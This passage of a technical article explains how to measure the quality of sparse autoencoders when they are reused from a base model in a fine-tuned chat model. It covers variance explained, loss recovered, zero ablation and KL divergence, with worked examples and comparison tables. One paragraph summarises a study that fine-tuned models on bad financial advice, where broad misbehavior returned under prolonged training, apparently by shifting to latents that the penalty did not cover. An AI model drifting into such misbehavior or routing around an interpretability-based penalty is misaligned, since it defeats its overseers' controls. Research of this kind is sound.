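# Measuring how well a sparse autoencoder works when spliced into a different language model

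## What it means to splice a sparse autoencoder into another model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a language model to describe the model's internal state. It takes the list of numbers that the language model computes at one point in its processing, represents that list with a few active units out of many thousands, and uses those units to approximately reconstruct the original numbers. Many of the units correspond to something a person can name, such as Chinese text or the opening words of a refusal, so SAEs have become a common tool in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

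Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations of one model, but they often use it on a related model, typically the chat version of the base model it was trained on. They usually check whether this works by splicing, which means replacing the second model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them, running the rest of the model, and measuring how much worse it predicts text.

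### Tokens, loss and layers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights on a very large amount of text so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

Cross-entropy loss is the score for this. On a single token it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, and its unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. If a model has seen "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80, the loss on that token is −ln 0.80, or about 0.22 nats. At a probability of 0.60 the loss is 0.51. The loss is 0 when the model is certain of the correct token, while a model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens would have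 a loss of 11.9 nats on every token.

The loss on a text is the average over its tokens. Raising e to the power of minus the loss gives a typical probability per token (the geometric mean). *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) uses the same conversion to describe a model's confidence in its own answers, with a mean log-probability of −0.05 corresponding to about 0.95 per token.

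Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from this vector and adds its output back in. In Qwen3-1.7B, the small open model at the center of Kazei's study, the vector has 2,048 entries and passes through 28 layers before a final projection converts it into scores for the roughly 152,000 tokens in the vocabulary. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. A large error in the stream therefore damages everything the model computes afterward, while a large error in one layer's output is only a small error in the stream, because each layer contributes a small part of the total.

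A pretrained model, called a base model, continues text but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it further, first on example conversations and then usually with some form of feedback on its answers, to produce a chat or instruction-tuned model. Training on example conversations minimizes the same −log p as pretraining, but on the responses in a set of prompt–response pairs. Fine-tuning changes the weights but normally not the architecture, so the chat model has the same number of layers as its base model and passes vectors of the same length between them. An SAE trained on one model therefore fits into the other, but whether it works well there has to be tested.

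### The autoencoder

Write x for the activation, a vector of n numbers from the residual stream at one token. An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder, which Lieberum and colleagues define as

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂(f) = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant vector, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The result, f(x), is a list of M non-negative numbers, with M much larger than n. The decoder then builds the reconstruction, x̂, by summing the columns of W_dec, each weighted by its entry in f(x), and adding another constant vector. A latent consists of one entry of f(x), which gives its strength on this token, and the corresponding column of W_dec, which gives its direction in the model's activation space. Many papers use the word "feature" for a latent, but Lieberum and colleagues reserve it for the concepts that the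 model itself is supposed to represent, which the latents may or may not match.

L0 is the average number of active (non-zero) latents per token. An SAE for Qwen3-1.7B might have about 32,000 latents, with 50 or 100 active at a time. Training reduces the squared error between x and x̂ while limiting or penalizing the number of active latents. An SAE with a higher L0 reconstructs better but is harder to interpret, so a reconstruction score means little without the L0.

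SAE designs differ mainly in the activation function σ. Suppose the encoder's raw scores for four latents are 2.9, 0.8, 0.3 and −1.1. A ReLU keeps every positive score, here three of them, and a penalty during training keeps the number of positive scores low. TopK keeps the k largest, so with k = 2 it keeps 2.9 and 0.8. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and keeps the scores above it unchanged. With all thresholds at 0.5, it also keeps 2.9 and 0.8.

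The choice of activation function matters once the SAE moves to another model. If fine-tuning shifts the activations slightly and the third score rises to 0.6, TopK still returns two latents, but JumpReLU returns three, so its L0 rises even though the SAE is unchanged. With a TopK SAE, a mismatch shows up only in reconstruction quality, whereas with a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE it can also show up in L0.

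### The splice, step by step

The source model is the one that supplied the SAE's training data, and the target model is the one under test. The procedure for an SAE from layer L is as follows.

1. Run the target model on a text in the ordinary way and record the loss. This is the clean loss.
2. Run the same text again and pause after layer L. There is now one residual-stream vector x for each token.
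3. Put each x through the source model's SAE, encoder and then decoder, to get x̂.
4. Overwrite x with x̂ and let the target model's remaining layers run on the replacement.
5. Record the loss again. Spliced loss minus clean loss is the loss added.

If the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.80 to 0.60 under the splice, the loss added on that token is 0.29 nats. In the second run, only the encoder and decoder come from outside the target model. The layers after L receive the reconstruction built from the active latents and lose whatever part of x the SAE failed to capture. Because later layers also use information from earlier tokens, one badly reconstructed vector near the start of a text can worsen predictions much further on.

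Lieberum and colleagues use the loss added, averaged over 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, as their main measure of fidelity for SAEs in the models they were trained on. Other measures are variance explained, which compares x̂ with x directly; loss recovered, which rescales the loss added; and KL divergence, which compares the full output distributions with and without the splice.

Two mechanical errors can look like a failure to transfer. First, the splice may be at the wrong point. Some papers count layers from zero and others from one, and Kazei notes that the stored "layer 28" state of Qwen3-1.7B is the vector after a final normalization, whereas the SAE works on the vector before it. Second, the scale may be wrong, because many groups normalize activations before training an SAE on them. Lieberum and colleagues build this scaling into the finished weights so that users can feed in raw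 activations, but if a release does not do this, the user has to apply the source model's scaling.

### Why researchers reuse an SAE

The reason they give most often is the compute and storage needed to train SAEs. Gemma Scope is a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained for its open Gemma 2 models. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity, and each was trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens of text. Lieberum and colleagues report that this took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of disk space for activations. Google DeepMind (2024) put the compute at about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B, one of the models under study. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the successor for the Gemma 3 models needed about 110 petabytes of storage and had over a trillion trained parameters.

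Training a single SAE takes much less compute than those totals suggest. Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips for an SAE with 131,000 latents. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day, not counting the time to produce the activations. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports training 30 SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, on about 500 million tokens each, in roughly 60 hours on two GPUs. A university group can therefore train a native SAE, one trained on the target model itself, for one layer of one fine-tune. It could not easily train SAEs for every layer at several sizes and repeat that for each new fine-tune. Even Google did not train SAEs from scratch for its chat models. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) started with the finished base-model SAEs and trained them a little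 further.

The supply of SAEs pushes the same way, because the public collections mostly cover base models. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, released SAEs for seven models in Alibaba's Qwen family, six of them base models. People mostly deploy the chat versions, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives this as its reason for training a separate set on the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. Anyone who wants to study a chat model with free tools will often find only a base model's SAE.

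Even if training took no compute, there would be another reason to use the same SAE for different models. Latents are numbered arbitrarily in each SAE, so latent 4,000 in one is unrelated to latent 4,000 in another trained separately. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, wanted to follow individual latents through 13 checkpoints of a training run, which would have required an extra matching step with separate SAEs. They trained one SAE on activations pooled from the starting model and all the later checkpoints. This takes more compute than reusing a finished SAE, but the SAE has at least been trained on activations from every model it describes. Most comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning keep the original SAE instead.

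### What reuse looks like in 2026

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) is a simple example. The source model is the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, and the targets are four further fine-tunes of it, on tasks such as arithmetic and refusing harmful requests. Chopra ran activations from all of them through the same frozen SAEs from the Gemma Scope 2 release. Fine-tuning barely changed the direction of the raw activations, whose cosine similarity before and after stayed at 0.96 or above (1 means the same direction). The latents changed much more. For the model trained on a logical-inference task, similarity at layer 22 was 0.960 for the activations and 0.557 for the latents.

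Chopra treats any change in the latents as a real change in the model because the SAE's weights stayed fixed. But a frozen SAE can also give odd latents when the new activations lie outside what it learned to describe, and latent similarity alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations. A reconstruction test in the fine-tuned model would help separate them. The same caution applies to Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), who used one SAE per model family in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* to compare versions tuned with six preference-training methods. They kept the starting model's SAE so that the set of latents would be consistent.

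This problem can affect comparisons between models without anyone noticing. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, studied how safety and language identity overlap inside three chat models. They trained 60 SAEs of their own for Llama and Qwen, and used the public Gemma Scope SAEs for all 42 layers of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Gemma Scope has SAEs trained on that chat model at only three layers, so the SAEs for nearly all 42 layers must have been trained on the base model. They report that safety and language latents are entangled in Llama and Qwen but largely separate in Gemma, and they interpret this as a difference in how the models organize safety. That may well be right, but part of the contrast could come from the SAEs, because Gemma is the only one of the three models they studied mostly through transferred SAEs, and those SAEs also have a different design.

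Some work uses an SAE to change a model, not only to inspect it. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) wanted to fine-tune a model on a narrow bad habit, such as giving wrong financial advice, without making it misbehave more generally. They used a public SAE to pick out latents in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that drive the general misbehavior, then added a penalty to the fine-tuning loss whenever those latents rose above their level in the original model. Misbehavior outside the training domain fell by 93% on average over six domains. This method needs the SAE to stay accurate on a model that changes at every training step. The misbehavior came back under prolonged training, and the paper's evidence is consistent with the model having shifted to other latents or layers that the penalty did not cover.

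### The question a splice test answers

An SAE raises the loss even in its own model, so no SAE is perfect, and none of these studies requires one to be. The useful question is whether the transferred SAE does about as well in the target model as a native SAE would.

*DLM-Scope* (2026) applies this design cleanly to Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. The study took one SAE from the base model and one from the instruction-tuned model, trained with identical settings, and spliced each into the instruction-tuned model. Because the target model and training settings are the same, a gap between the two SAEs can be attributed to the model each came from. If, hypothetically, the instruction-tuned model's own SAE adds 0.10 nats of loss and the base model's SAE adds 0.13, transfer accounts for only 0.03 nats. Measuring that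 effect requires both figures.

The first systematic tests of this kind, from 2024, showed that SAEs usually transfer between a base model and its chat version, with some clear exceptions. How far these results justify reusing SAEs is still open to interpretation. Ustaomeroglu and Qu cite them as evidence that many SAE features are stable enough to move between related models, while Chopra cites them to show how fragile an SAE's reconstructions become after fine-tuning.

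## Measuring how much of the activation is reconstructed

Comparing each reconstruction with the activation it came from takes the least compute of any check on a transferred SAE, because it doesn't require splicing. Papers usually report the result as the percentage of variance explained. They compute this percentage in several ways, and two of them can differ by a few percentage points or by thousands on the same activations.

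### From squared error to variance explained

Take a text of N tokens, and write x_i for the activation at token i and x̂_i for its reconstruction. The mean squared error (MSE) is

MSE = (1/N) Σ ‖x_i − x̂_i‖²

where ‖·‖² means the sum of the squares of a vector's entries. Some code also divides by the number of entries, which for Qwen3-1.7B makes the figure 2,048 times smaller. With or without that step, an MSE means little by itself. An MSE of 50 is small if the activations lie at an average squared distance of 5,000 from their mean, and very large if that distance is 10.

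Researchers therefore divide the error by that of a baseline. The usual baseline ignores the input and always predicts the mean activation, μ, so its average squared error is simply the variance of the activations. The quotient is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = Σ ‖x_i − x̂_i‖² / Σ ‖x_i − μ‖²

variance explained = 1 − FVU

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) uses this formula to compare two ways of training SAEs. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports the FVU as "normalized MSE".

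A perfect reconstruction scores 1, always predicting the mean scores 0, and there is no lower limit. At a score of −0.5, the squared error is 1.5 times the variance, so the SAE is less accurate than replacing every activation with the mean. Negative scores should be rare in the source model, because training can always reach about 0 by setting the decoder's constant vector to the mean and leaving every latent off. A transferred SAE has no such guarantee, because its constant vector was learned on a different model.

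### Variance around the mean or around zero

He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, a collection of 256 SAEs for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, define explained variance differently:

EV = 1 − ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖²

The denominator here is the squared length of the activation. *DLM-Scope* also divides by the squared length, after averaging it over tokens. A score of 0 on this uncentred version means that the SAE does no better than predicting zero, which is a much easier baseline to beat than predicting the mean activation when that mean is large.

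For example, suppose the activations are single numbers with mean 10 and variance 1, and the SAE's mean squared error is 0.5. The centred score is 1 − 0.5/1, or 50%. The average of x² is 10² + 1 = 101, so the uncentred score is 1 − 0.5/101, or 99.5%. Always predicting the mean, 10, would give a centred score of 0% and an uncentred score of 99.0%.

The average squared norm of the activations equals their variance plus ‖μ‖², so the uncentred FVU is the centred FVU multiplied by variance / (variance + ‖μ‖²). This multiplier depends only on the activations.

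Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, posted scores that allow a check on real activations. He was testing k-means clustering, which sorts activations into groups and replaces each one with the center of its group, on the small model Pythia-70M. He first forgot to subtract the mean. Correcting this lowered the score with 4,096 clusters from 80.4% to 72.0% at layer 4 and from 88.9% to 85.7% at layer 3. Dividing the unexplained share before the correction by the share after it gives a multiplier of about 0.70 at layer 4 and 0.78 at layer 3, so the mean accounted for about 30% and 22% of the average squared norm, respectively. His runs with 16,384 clusters give the same two multipliers.

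Those corrections are far smaller than the one in the toy example, but they vary by layer and will vary by model too. An uncentred score from one model is not comparable with a centred score from another, and converting between them requires knowing the norm of the mean.

The uncentred version also narrows the gap between a transferred SAE and a native one. Suppose the native SAE explains 80% of the variance in the target and the transferred SAE explains 74%. With the layer 4 multiplier, the uncentred scores would be 86.0% and 81.8%. With the toy distribution they would be 99.80% and 99.74%, which most readers would call a perfect transfer. The ratio of the unexplained shares is 1.3 in all three cases, because the denominator cancels. This means the transferred SAE has 30% more squared error than the native one, a figure that is safer to report than the difference between the two percentages.

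### Pooling tokens or averaging ratios

The formula from Brzozowski and Chung adds up the error over all tokens, adds up the squared distances from the mean, and divides once. The alternative is to divide separately for each token and then average the ratios:

averaged FVU = (1/N) Σ ( ‖x_i − x̂_i‖² / ‖x_i − μ‖² )

The formula in *Llama Scope* covers a single activation and leaves open which of the two applies to a whole text.

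The choice matters most when a few activations are extreme. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 tokens each have a squared distance from the mean of 1 and a squared error of 0.3, while the last token has a squared distance of 1,000 and a squared error of 100,000.

- Averaged: each ordinary token scores 0.7 and the extreme one scores 1 − 100 = −99. The mean is (999 × 0.7 − 99) / 1,000, or about 60%.
- Pooled: the total error is about 100,300 and the total squared distance is 1,999. The score is 1 − 50.2, or about −4,900%.

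Without the extreme token, both methods give 70%. With it, the averaged score makes a severe failure on one token look like a modest loss of quality everywhere, while the pooled score is so low that it hides how well the SAE reconstructs the other 999. A careful test therefore also includes the score without the extreme tokens. Transferred SAEs do have this problem in practice, mostly at special tokens.

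Tokens very close to the mean can instead distort the averaged score. If the last token had a squared distance of 0.001 from the mean and the same error as its neighbors, 0.3, its ratio of error to squared distance would be 300. The averaged score would drop to 40%, while the pooled score would stay at 70%.

Heimersheim concluded that SAELens, an open-source library for training and running SAEs, calculated variance explained by averaging per-token ratios. The code sums squares over the entries of each vector, divides, and then takes the mean of the ratios across tokens. Another reader mistook this for the pooled version because the code sums squares before dividing. Heimersheim considers the pooled formula the sensible one and was discussing a change with maintainers, so a variance-explained score from SAELens should come with the library's version number to show which method produced it.

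He found the discrepancy after comparing his own pooled scores for clustering with published SAE scores that used averaged ratios. In that comparison, clustering, which is equivalent to an SAE with a single active latent, seemed to match SAEs with an L0 above 100. Once he computed every score the same way, clustering explained 72% to 87% of the variance, about as much as plain SAEs and less than the better ones.

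For SAEs running in the model they were trained on, Heimersheim found the two versions roughly proportional, with a different ratio at each layer, so he thinks researchers can rank SAEs with either version as long as they use the same one throughout. He assumes that reconstruction is not systematically better or worse for activations near the mean. This assumption is weakest in a transfer test, where the error may be concentrated on a few activations far from the mean.

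Gao and colleagues subtract the average of each activation's entries from that activation and scale the result to length one before passing it to the SAE and computing any error, so an unusually long activation counts no more than any other. Another variant, which Heimersheim also mentions, computes the FVU separately for each entry of the vector and averages the results. If one entry has variance 100 and error 10, and another has variance 1 and error 1, the ordinary formula gives 89% of variance explained and this one gives 45%.

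### What changes in a transfer test

Fine-tuning can change the mean of the activations, but the SAE still uses the old mean. In the 2024 code of SAELens, an SAE can subtract its decoder's constant vector from the input before encoding, and it adds the vector back after decoding. Suppose that vector equals the source model's mean of 10, and the target's activations have mean 12 and variance 1. With no latents active, the SAE outputs 10 for every token, and its mean squared error is the variance plus the squared shift, 1 + 4 = 5. The centred score is 1 − 5/1, or −400%. The uncentred score is 1 − 5/145, or 96.6%, even though the output contains no information about individual tokens.

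A real SAE would recover some of the shift through its latents. But a TopK SAE would then use some of its k active latents on every token to encode this constant offset, leaving fewer to encode what distinguishes one token from another.

The mean in the denominator should be the target model's mean activation over the same test tokens. If a script reuses a stored mean from the source model, the denominator in this example grows from 1 to 5 and the score rises from −400% to 0%, even though the reconstruction is the same.

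The typical length of the activations can also differ between the two models. An SAE's scaling factor is fitted to the source model. He and colleagues, for example, compute theirs from the average activation norm there. If the target's activations are 10% shorter, the SAE receives inputs 10% smaller than those it was trained on. Gao and colleagues' method of scaling each activation separately avoids this problem, and SAELens has a similar option that restores the original length after decoding.

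When a latent has a threshold, a small change in the activation's length can cause a larger reconstruction error. He et al. train with TopK but then switch to a fixed threshold, set so that K latents are active on average on the training distribution. Consider a latent with a threshold of 0.5 that scores 0.54 on some token in the source model. If its encoder bias is zero, a 10% shorter activation lowers the score to 0.49, and the latent turns off. The reconstruction then loses the latent's whole contribution, whereas with a plain ReLU it would lose only a tenth of it.

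Finally, variance explained depends on the variance of the target model's activations, which fine-tuning can change. Suppose an SAE has an error of 0.3 in the source model, where the variance is 1, and an error of 0.4 in the target model, where the variance is 1.5. Variance explained rises from 70% to 73%, although the error has grown by a third. Comparing the SAE's scores in the two models therefore mixes the change in error with the change in variance. Comparing it with a native SAE avoids this, because the variance is then the same for both.

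### What the score leaves out

Even a correctly computed score doesn't measure whether the latents mean anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one latent active at a time, by having a latent for every possible vector, and would be useless for interpretation. Heimersheim's clustering result is a less extreme example of the same problem.

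The more serious limitation for splicing is that squared error weights each direction in the activation space by its size. Suppose the total variance is 100, and the direction that determines whether a chat model refuses a request has a variance of 0.5. An SAE that drops this direction entirely loses only half a percentage point of variance explained. Fine-tuning may well create small directions like this that are important for behavior, and an SAE trained on the base model is likely to miss them. Conversely, an error along a large direction that the later layers don't use lowers the score without changing the predictions.

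Gao and colleagues compared reconstruction error with the loss added to the model's predictions, within a single model. When they held L0 fixed and changed only the size of the SAE, the added loss varied smoothly with the MSE. The relation differed between SAE designs, however. In GPT-2 small with 128 active latents, TopK SAEs added less loss than other SAEs with the same MSE.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar result for native SAEs in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B. Raising the target L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed the variance explained, averaged over layers, but generally reduced the loss added. Variance explained also stayed high through almost the whole network, while the residual-stream SAEs harmed the model's predictions noticeably more in layers 2 to 4 than in earlier layers.

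## Measuring how much the model's predictions change

Variance explained does not account for which directions the later layers use. A splice test runs those layers and measures the damage to the model's predictions. Researchers summarize this damage as loss added, loss recovered or KL divergence. All three come from the same runs, but one can show harm from a splice when another shows none.

### Loss added and loss recovered

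Write L_clean for the clean loss, L_splice for the spliced loss, and L_zero for the loss under zero ablation, when a vector of zeros replaces the activation. Then

loss added = L_splice − L_clean

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_splice) / (L_zero − L_clean) = 1 − loss added / (L_zero − L_clean)

A loss added of 0.30 nats multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by e^−0.30, or 0.74. Loss recovered is 100% if the splice leaves the loss unchanged and 0% if it raises the loss as much as zero ablation does. It is above 100% if the splice lowers the loss, and below 0% if the splice raises the loss more than zero ablation does.

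Loss recovered against zero ablation remains a common measure in 2026. It is the cross-entropy score in SAEBench, the most widely used suite of SAE benchmarks. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives SAEBench's formulas. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) used the measure to study how much training data an SAE needs, and Brzozowski and Chung used it alongside variance explained.

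Mendoza-Smith (2026) reports in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE with 293 times fewer learned decoder values kept 84% of the loss recovered by an ordinary SAE on Qwen2.5-3B. If, for example, the ordinary SAE recovers 98% of the loss and zero ablation adds 10 nats, the smaller SAE recovers about 82% and adds about 1.8 nats. This cuts the typical probability of the correct token to about a sixth of its original value. That may still be a good trade for the storage saved, but a reader would expect much milder damage from the 84% figure.

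### A high score on a damaged model

The first systematic comparison of transferred and native SAEs, in 2024, included a case where loss recovered looked excellent but the splice did visible harm. The target model was Mistral-7B-Instruct, the chat version of an open 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral AI. The researchers had it write replies to about 50 instructions from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, then spliced in each SAE at the reply tokens only. They ran the same kind of test on the chat versions of two smaller models, Qwen1.5 0.5B and the first-generation Gemma 2B. All of the results exclude outlier activations.

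Results on rollouts, the replies written by the chat model:

| Target model | SAE | L0 | Clean loss | Spliced loss | Loss added | Zero-ablation loss | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | native | 168 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 12.92 | 97.67% | 54.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | transferred | 190 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 12.92 | 97.42% | 49.7% |
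| Qwen1.5 0.5B chat | native | 43 | 0.62 | 1.20 | 0.58 | 14.68 | 95.87% | 66.6% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B chat | transferred | 30 | 0.62 | 1.31 | 0.69 | 14.68 | 95.13% | 57.0% |
| Gemma v1 2B chat | native | 79 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 12.73 | 96.72% | 70.8% |
| Gemma v1 2B chat | transferred | 371 | 0.32 | 19.45 | 19.13 | 12.73 | −54.10% | −4,517% |

For Mistral, the transferred SAE recovers 97.4% of the loss, but the loss still triples, from 0.16 to 0.49 nats. The typical probability the model gives its own next token falls from 0.85 without an SAE to 0.61 with the transferred SAE and 0.63 with the native one. The transfer therefore accounts for only 0.03 nats of the increase, and the other 0.30 comes from using any SAE of this kind at that layer.

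The 0.30 is hard to see in loss recovered because the denominator is so large. The gap between clean and zero-ablation loss is 12.76 nats, so each percentage point equals about 0.13 nats, nearly as much as the model's clean loss. On this text, a model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.10 would still recover 83%.

Rescaling the added loss leaves the ratio between the two SAEs about the same if they are compared by the share of loss left unrecovered. That share is 2.58% for the transferred SAE and 2.33% for the native one, a ratio of about 1.1, which matches the ratio of loss added (0.33 to 0.30). For the Qwen model, the transferred SAE adds 19% more loss than the native one, although loss recovered differs by less than a percentage point. The transferred Qwen SAE also uses fewer active latents, so sparsity may explain some of that gap.

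### Why zero ablation is a weak baseline

Zero ablation can leave a model giving every token the same probability. With the activations at every position set to zero, Mistral-7B-Instruct has a loss of 10.37 on ordinary text. This equals ln 32,000, the loss from assigning equal probability to each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The probabilities are equal because Mistral's layers have no constant terms, so a layer that receives only zeros adds only zeros, and the final scores are all the same. The first-generation Gemma 2B gives the same result, with a loss of 12.45 and a vocabulary of 256,000.

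A model can also do worse than a uniform guess. Qwen1.5 has constant terms in its attention layers, and its zero-ablation loss on the same kind of text is about one nat above the uniform value. Mistral's loss of 12.92 on rollouts is also above the uniform value, probably because the untouched prompt tokens still push the later layers toward wrong answers.

Loss recovered therefore places an SAE on a scale from a model with no knowledge to the full model. Most of that scale is easy to cover, and knowing which tokens are common and which usually follow each other is enough to cover a large share of it. The differences that matter between SAEs are in the last few percent.

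Zero ablation does much less damage when the SAE sits on the output of a single attention or feed-forward layer, because the residual stream still carries everything from the other layers. Suppose deleting the output adds 0.05 nats of loss and splicing in an SAE adds 0.01. The SAE's loss recovered is 80%, well below the native Mistral SAE's 97.67%, even though splicing in the Mistral SAE adds thirty times as much loss. Loss recovered scores from different places in a model are therefore not comparable.

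Poor dictionaries can also score well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose decoder directions stayed fixed at random values. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, freezing the decoder cut variance explained from 85% to 57%, yet frozen SAEs did only modestly worse on SAEBench's loss and KL scores. SAEs whose decoder directions could move only a little from their random starting values came close to fully trained ReLU SAEs on these scores and sometimes beat them.

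Ghosh and colleagues similarly found that SAEs trained on 5 million tokens recovered nearly as much loss as SAEs trained on 500 million, even when their latents were very different. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the latents closely matched those of the fully trained SAE after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that SAEs trained directly to preserve the model's predictions had similar cross-entropy scores to other SAEs but did notably worse on several tests of their latents. A good splice score in the target model is therefore weak evidence that the latents mean the same thing there as in the source model.

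### Replacing the baseline or dropping it

One response is to use a stronger baseline, such as mean ablation, which replaces each activation with an average over many texts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes this average over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position, and also describes an "optimal" version, which uses the constant that gives the lowest loss. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, use the batch mean as their baseline because zeroing the residual stream inflates the score.

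For a whole residual stream, even the best constant is a weak baseline. If every position holds the same vector, the later layers have no information about which tokens are in the text, so the model makes the same prediction everywhere. At best, that prediction matches how common each token is. A mean baseline lowers the percentages, but it still compares the SAE with a model that has no information about the text. It also makes the score depend on which texts are used to compute the mean. In a transfer test, the mean should come from the target model's activations.

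The simplest alternative is to report the added loss in nats, alongside the clean loss. Delisle and Tan (2026) call this added loss the "splice cost" in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Changing how their SAEs handle the single direction that dominates the variance in many models reduced the splice cost by up to 44% at the same sparsity. Readers can interpret the added loss without knowing the zero-ablation loss, and can calculate loss recovered if they do know it.

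Loss added also has a weakness, which is that a nat matters more when the loss is low. Raising the loss from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than raising it from 4.5 to 5.0, because a model reaches 4.5 early in training and needs enormous amounts of compute to remove the last few tenths of a nat.

Gao and colleagues therefore prefer to express the damage as training compute. Their reasoning starts from a curve L(C), which gives the loss that a model of the same family reaches with pretraining compute C. The steps are:

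1. Splice in the SAE and measure L_splice.
2. Find the compute C′ at which the curve gives the same loss, so that L(C′) = L_splice.
3. Report C′ as a share of the compute that trained the full model.

Suppose a model has a clean loss of 1.70 and a zero-ablation loss of 10.37, and a similar model trained with a tenth of the compute has a loss of 1.85. An SAE that adds 0.15 nats to the first model's loss recovers 98.3% of the loss, but it also makes the model's loss equal to that of the model trained with less compute. Gao and colleagues found a similar result when they spliced an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4. The loss recovered was 98.2%, and the spliced model's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Rough estimates on research forums in 2024 put the equivalent figure for most other SAEs between 1% and 10% of the original model's pretraining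 compute.

Compute-equivalent loss is hard to estimate because it requires a curve of loss against training compute, fitted to a series of smaller models trained in the same way. Loss changes so slowly with compute that small errors in the fit become large errors in the compute estimate. The curve also describes pretraining on ordinary text, which makes it a poor fit for chat models. Instruction tuning raised Mistral's clean loss on such text from 1.51 to 1.70, so the chat model looks like a smaller model even without an SAE spliced in. The method does not work on rollouts, because each model predicts its own writing easily and a smaller model's loss on the chat model's writing would not be comparable. In a transfer test, compute-equivalent loss is most useful for judging the native SAE on the base model. The comparison between the two SAEs in the chat model can be reported in nats.

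### KL divergence

Loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, whereas KL divergence compares the whole distribution. Write P(v) for the probability that the unspliced model gives to token v, and Q(v) for the probability that the spliced model gives it. At one position,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) ln( P(v) / Q(v) )

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Researchers then average over positions. KL is 0 when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so no splice can appear to improve on the original.

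Take a vocabulary of three tokens, with P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and Q = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The splice has moved 0.2 of probability from the first token to the second, and

KL(P‖Q) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) = 0.236 − 0.139 + 0 = 0.097

The change in loss at this position depends on which token comes next, even though the change in the distribution is the same in all three cases. If the first token comes next, the loss rises by ln(0.7/0.5), or 0.336. If the second comes next, the loss falls by 0.693. If the third comes next, the loss doesn't change.

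#### When the two measures agree

Suppose that the next token in the test text follows some distribution R. This might be what human authors would write at that point, and it need not match either model. The expected loss added is

Σ R(v) ln( P(v) / Q(v) ) = KL(R‖Q) − KL(R‖P)

The left side is the KL formula with R in place of P as the weight. The two measures are therefore equal for every possible splice only if R = P, which means that the target model generated the text by sampling each token from its full distribution at temperature 1. (Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before sampling, and a temperature of 1 leaves it unchanged.) For any other text, the two measures would be equal only by coincidence. The right side shows that loss added is negative whenever the spliced model is closer to the text's distribution than the original model was.

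In the example, different texts give these values:

- The target model samples at temperature 1, so R = P. The expected loss added is 0.7 × 0.336 − 0.2 × 0.693 = 0.097, equal to the KL.
- Human authors prefer the second token, with R = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The expected loss added is −0.21, and the splice seems to have helped.
- The target model always picks its most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. The loss added is 0.336, more than three times the KL.

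The 2024 tests used greedy decoding for the Mistral rollouts, so the loss added of 0.33 isn't an estimate of the KL and could be above or below it. Loss on greedy text falls when a splice makes the model more certain of its top token. With Q = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), for example, the greedy loss added is −0.25 although the KL is 0.17.

KL is less noisy than the added loss, even when the text is sampled from the model at temperature 1. In the example, the loss added at a single position has a mean of 0.097 and a standard deviation of 0.41, so reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 1,700 such positions. KL gives exactly 0.097 from one position because it averages over all possible next tokens, while the added loss depends on which token was sampled.

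#### The claim that they are the same

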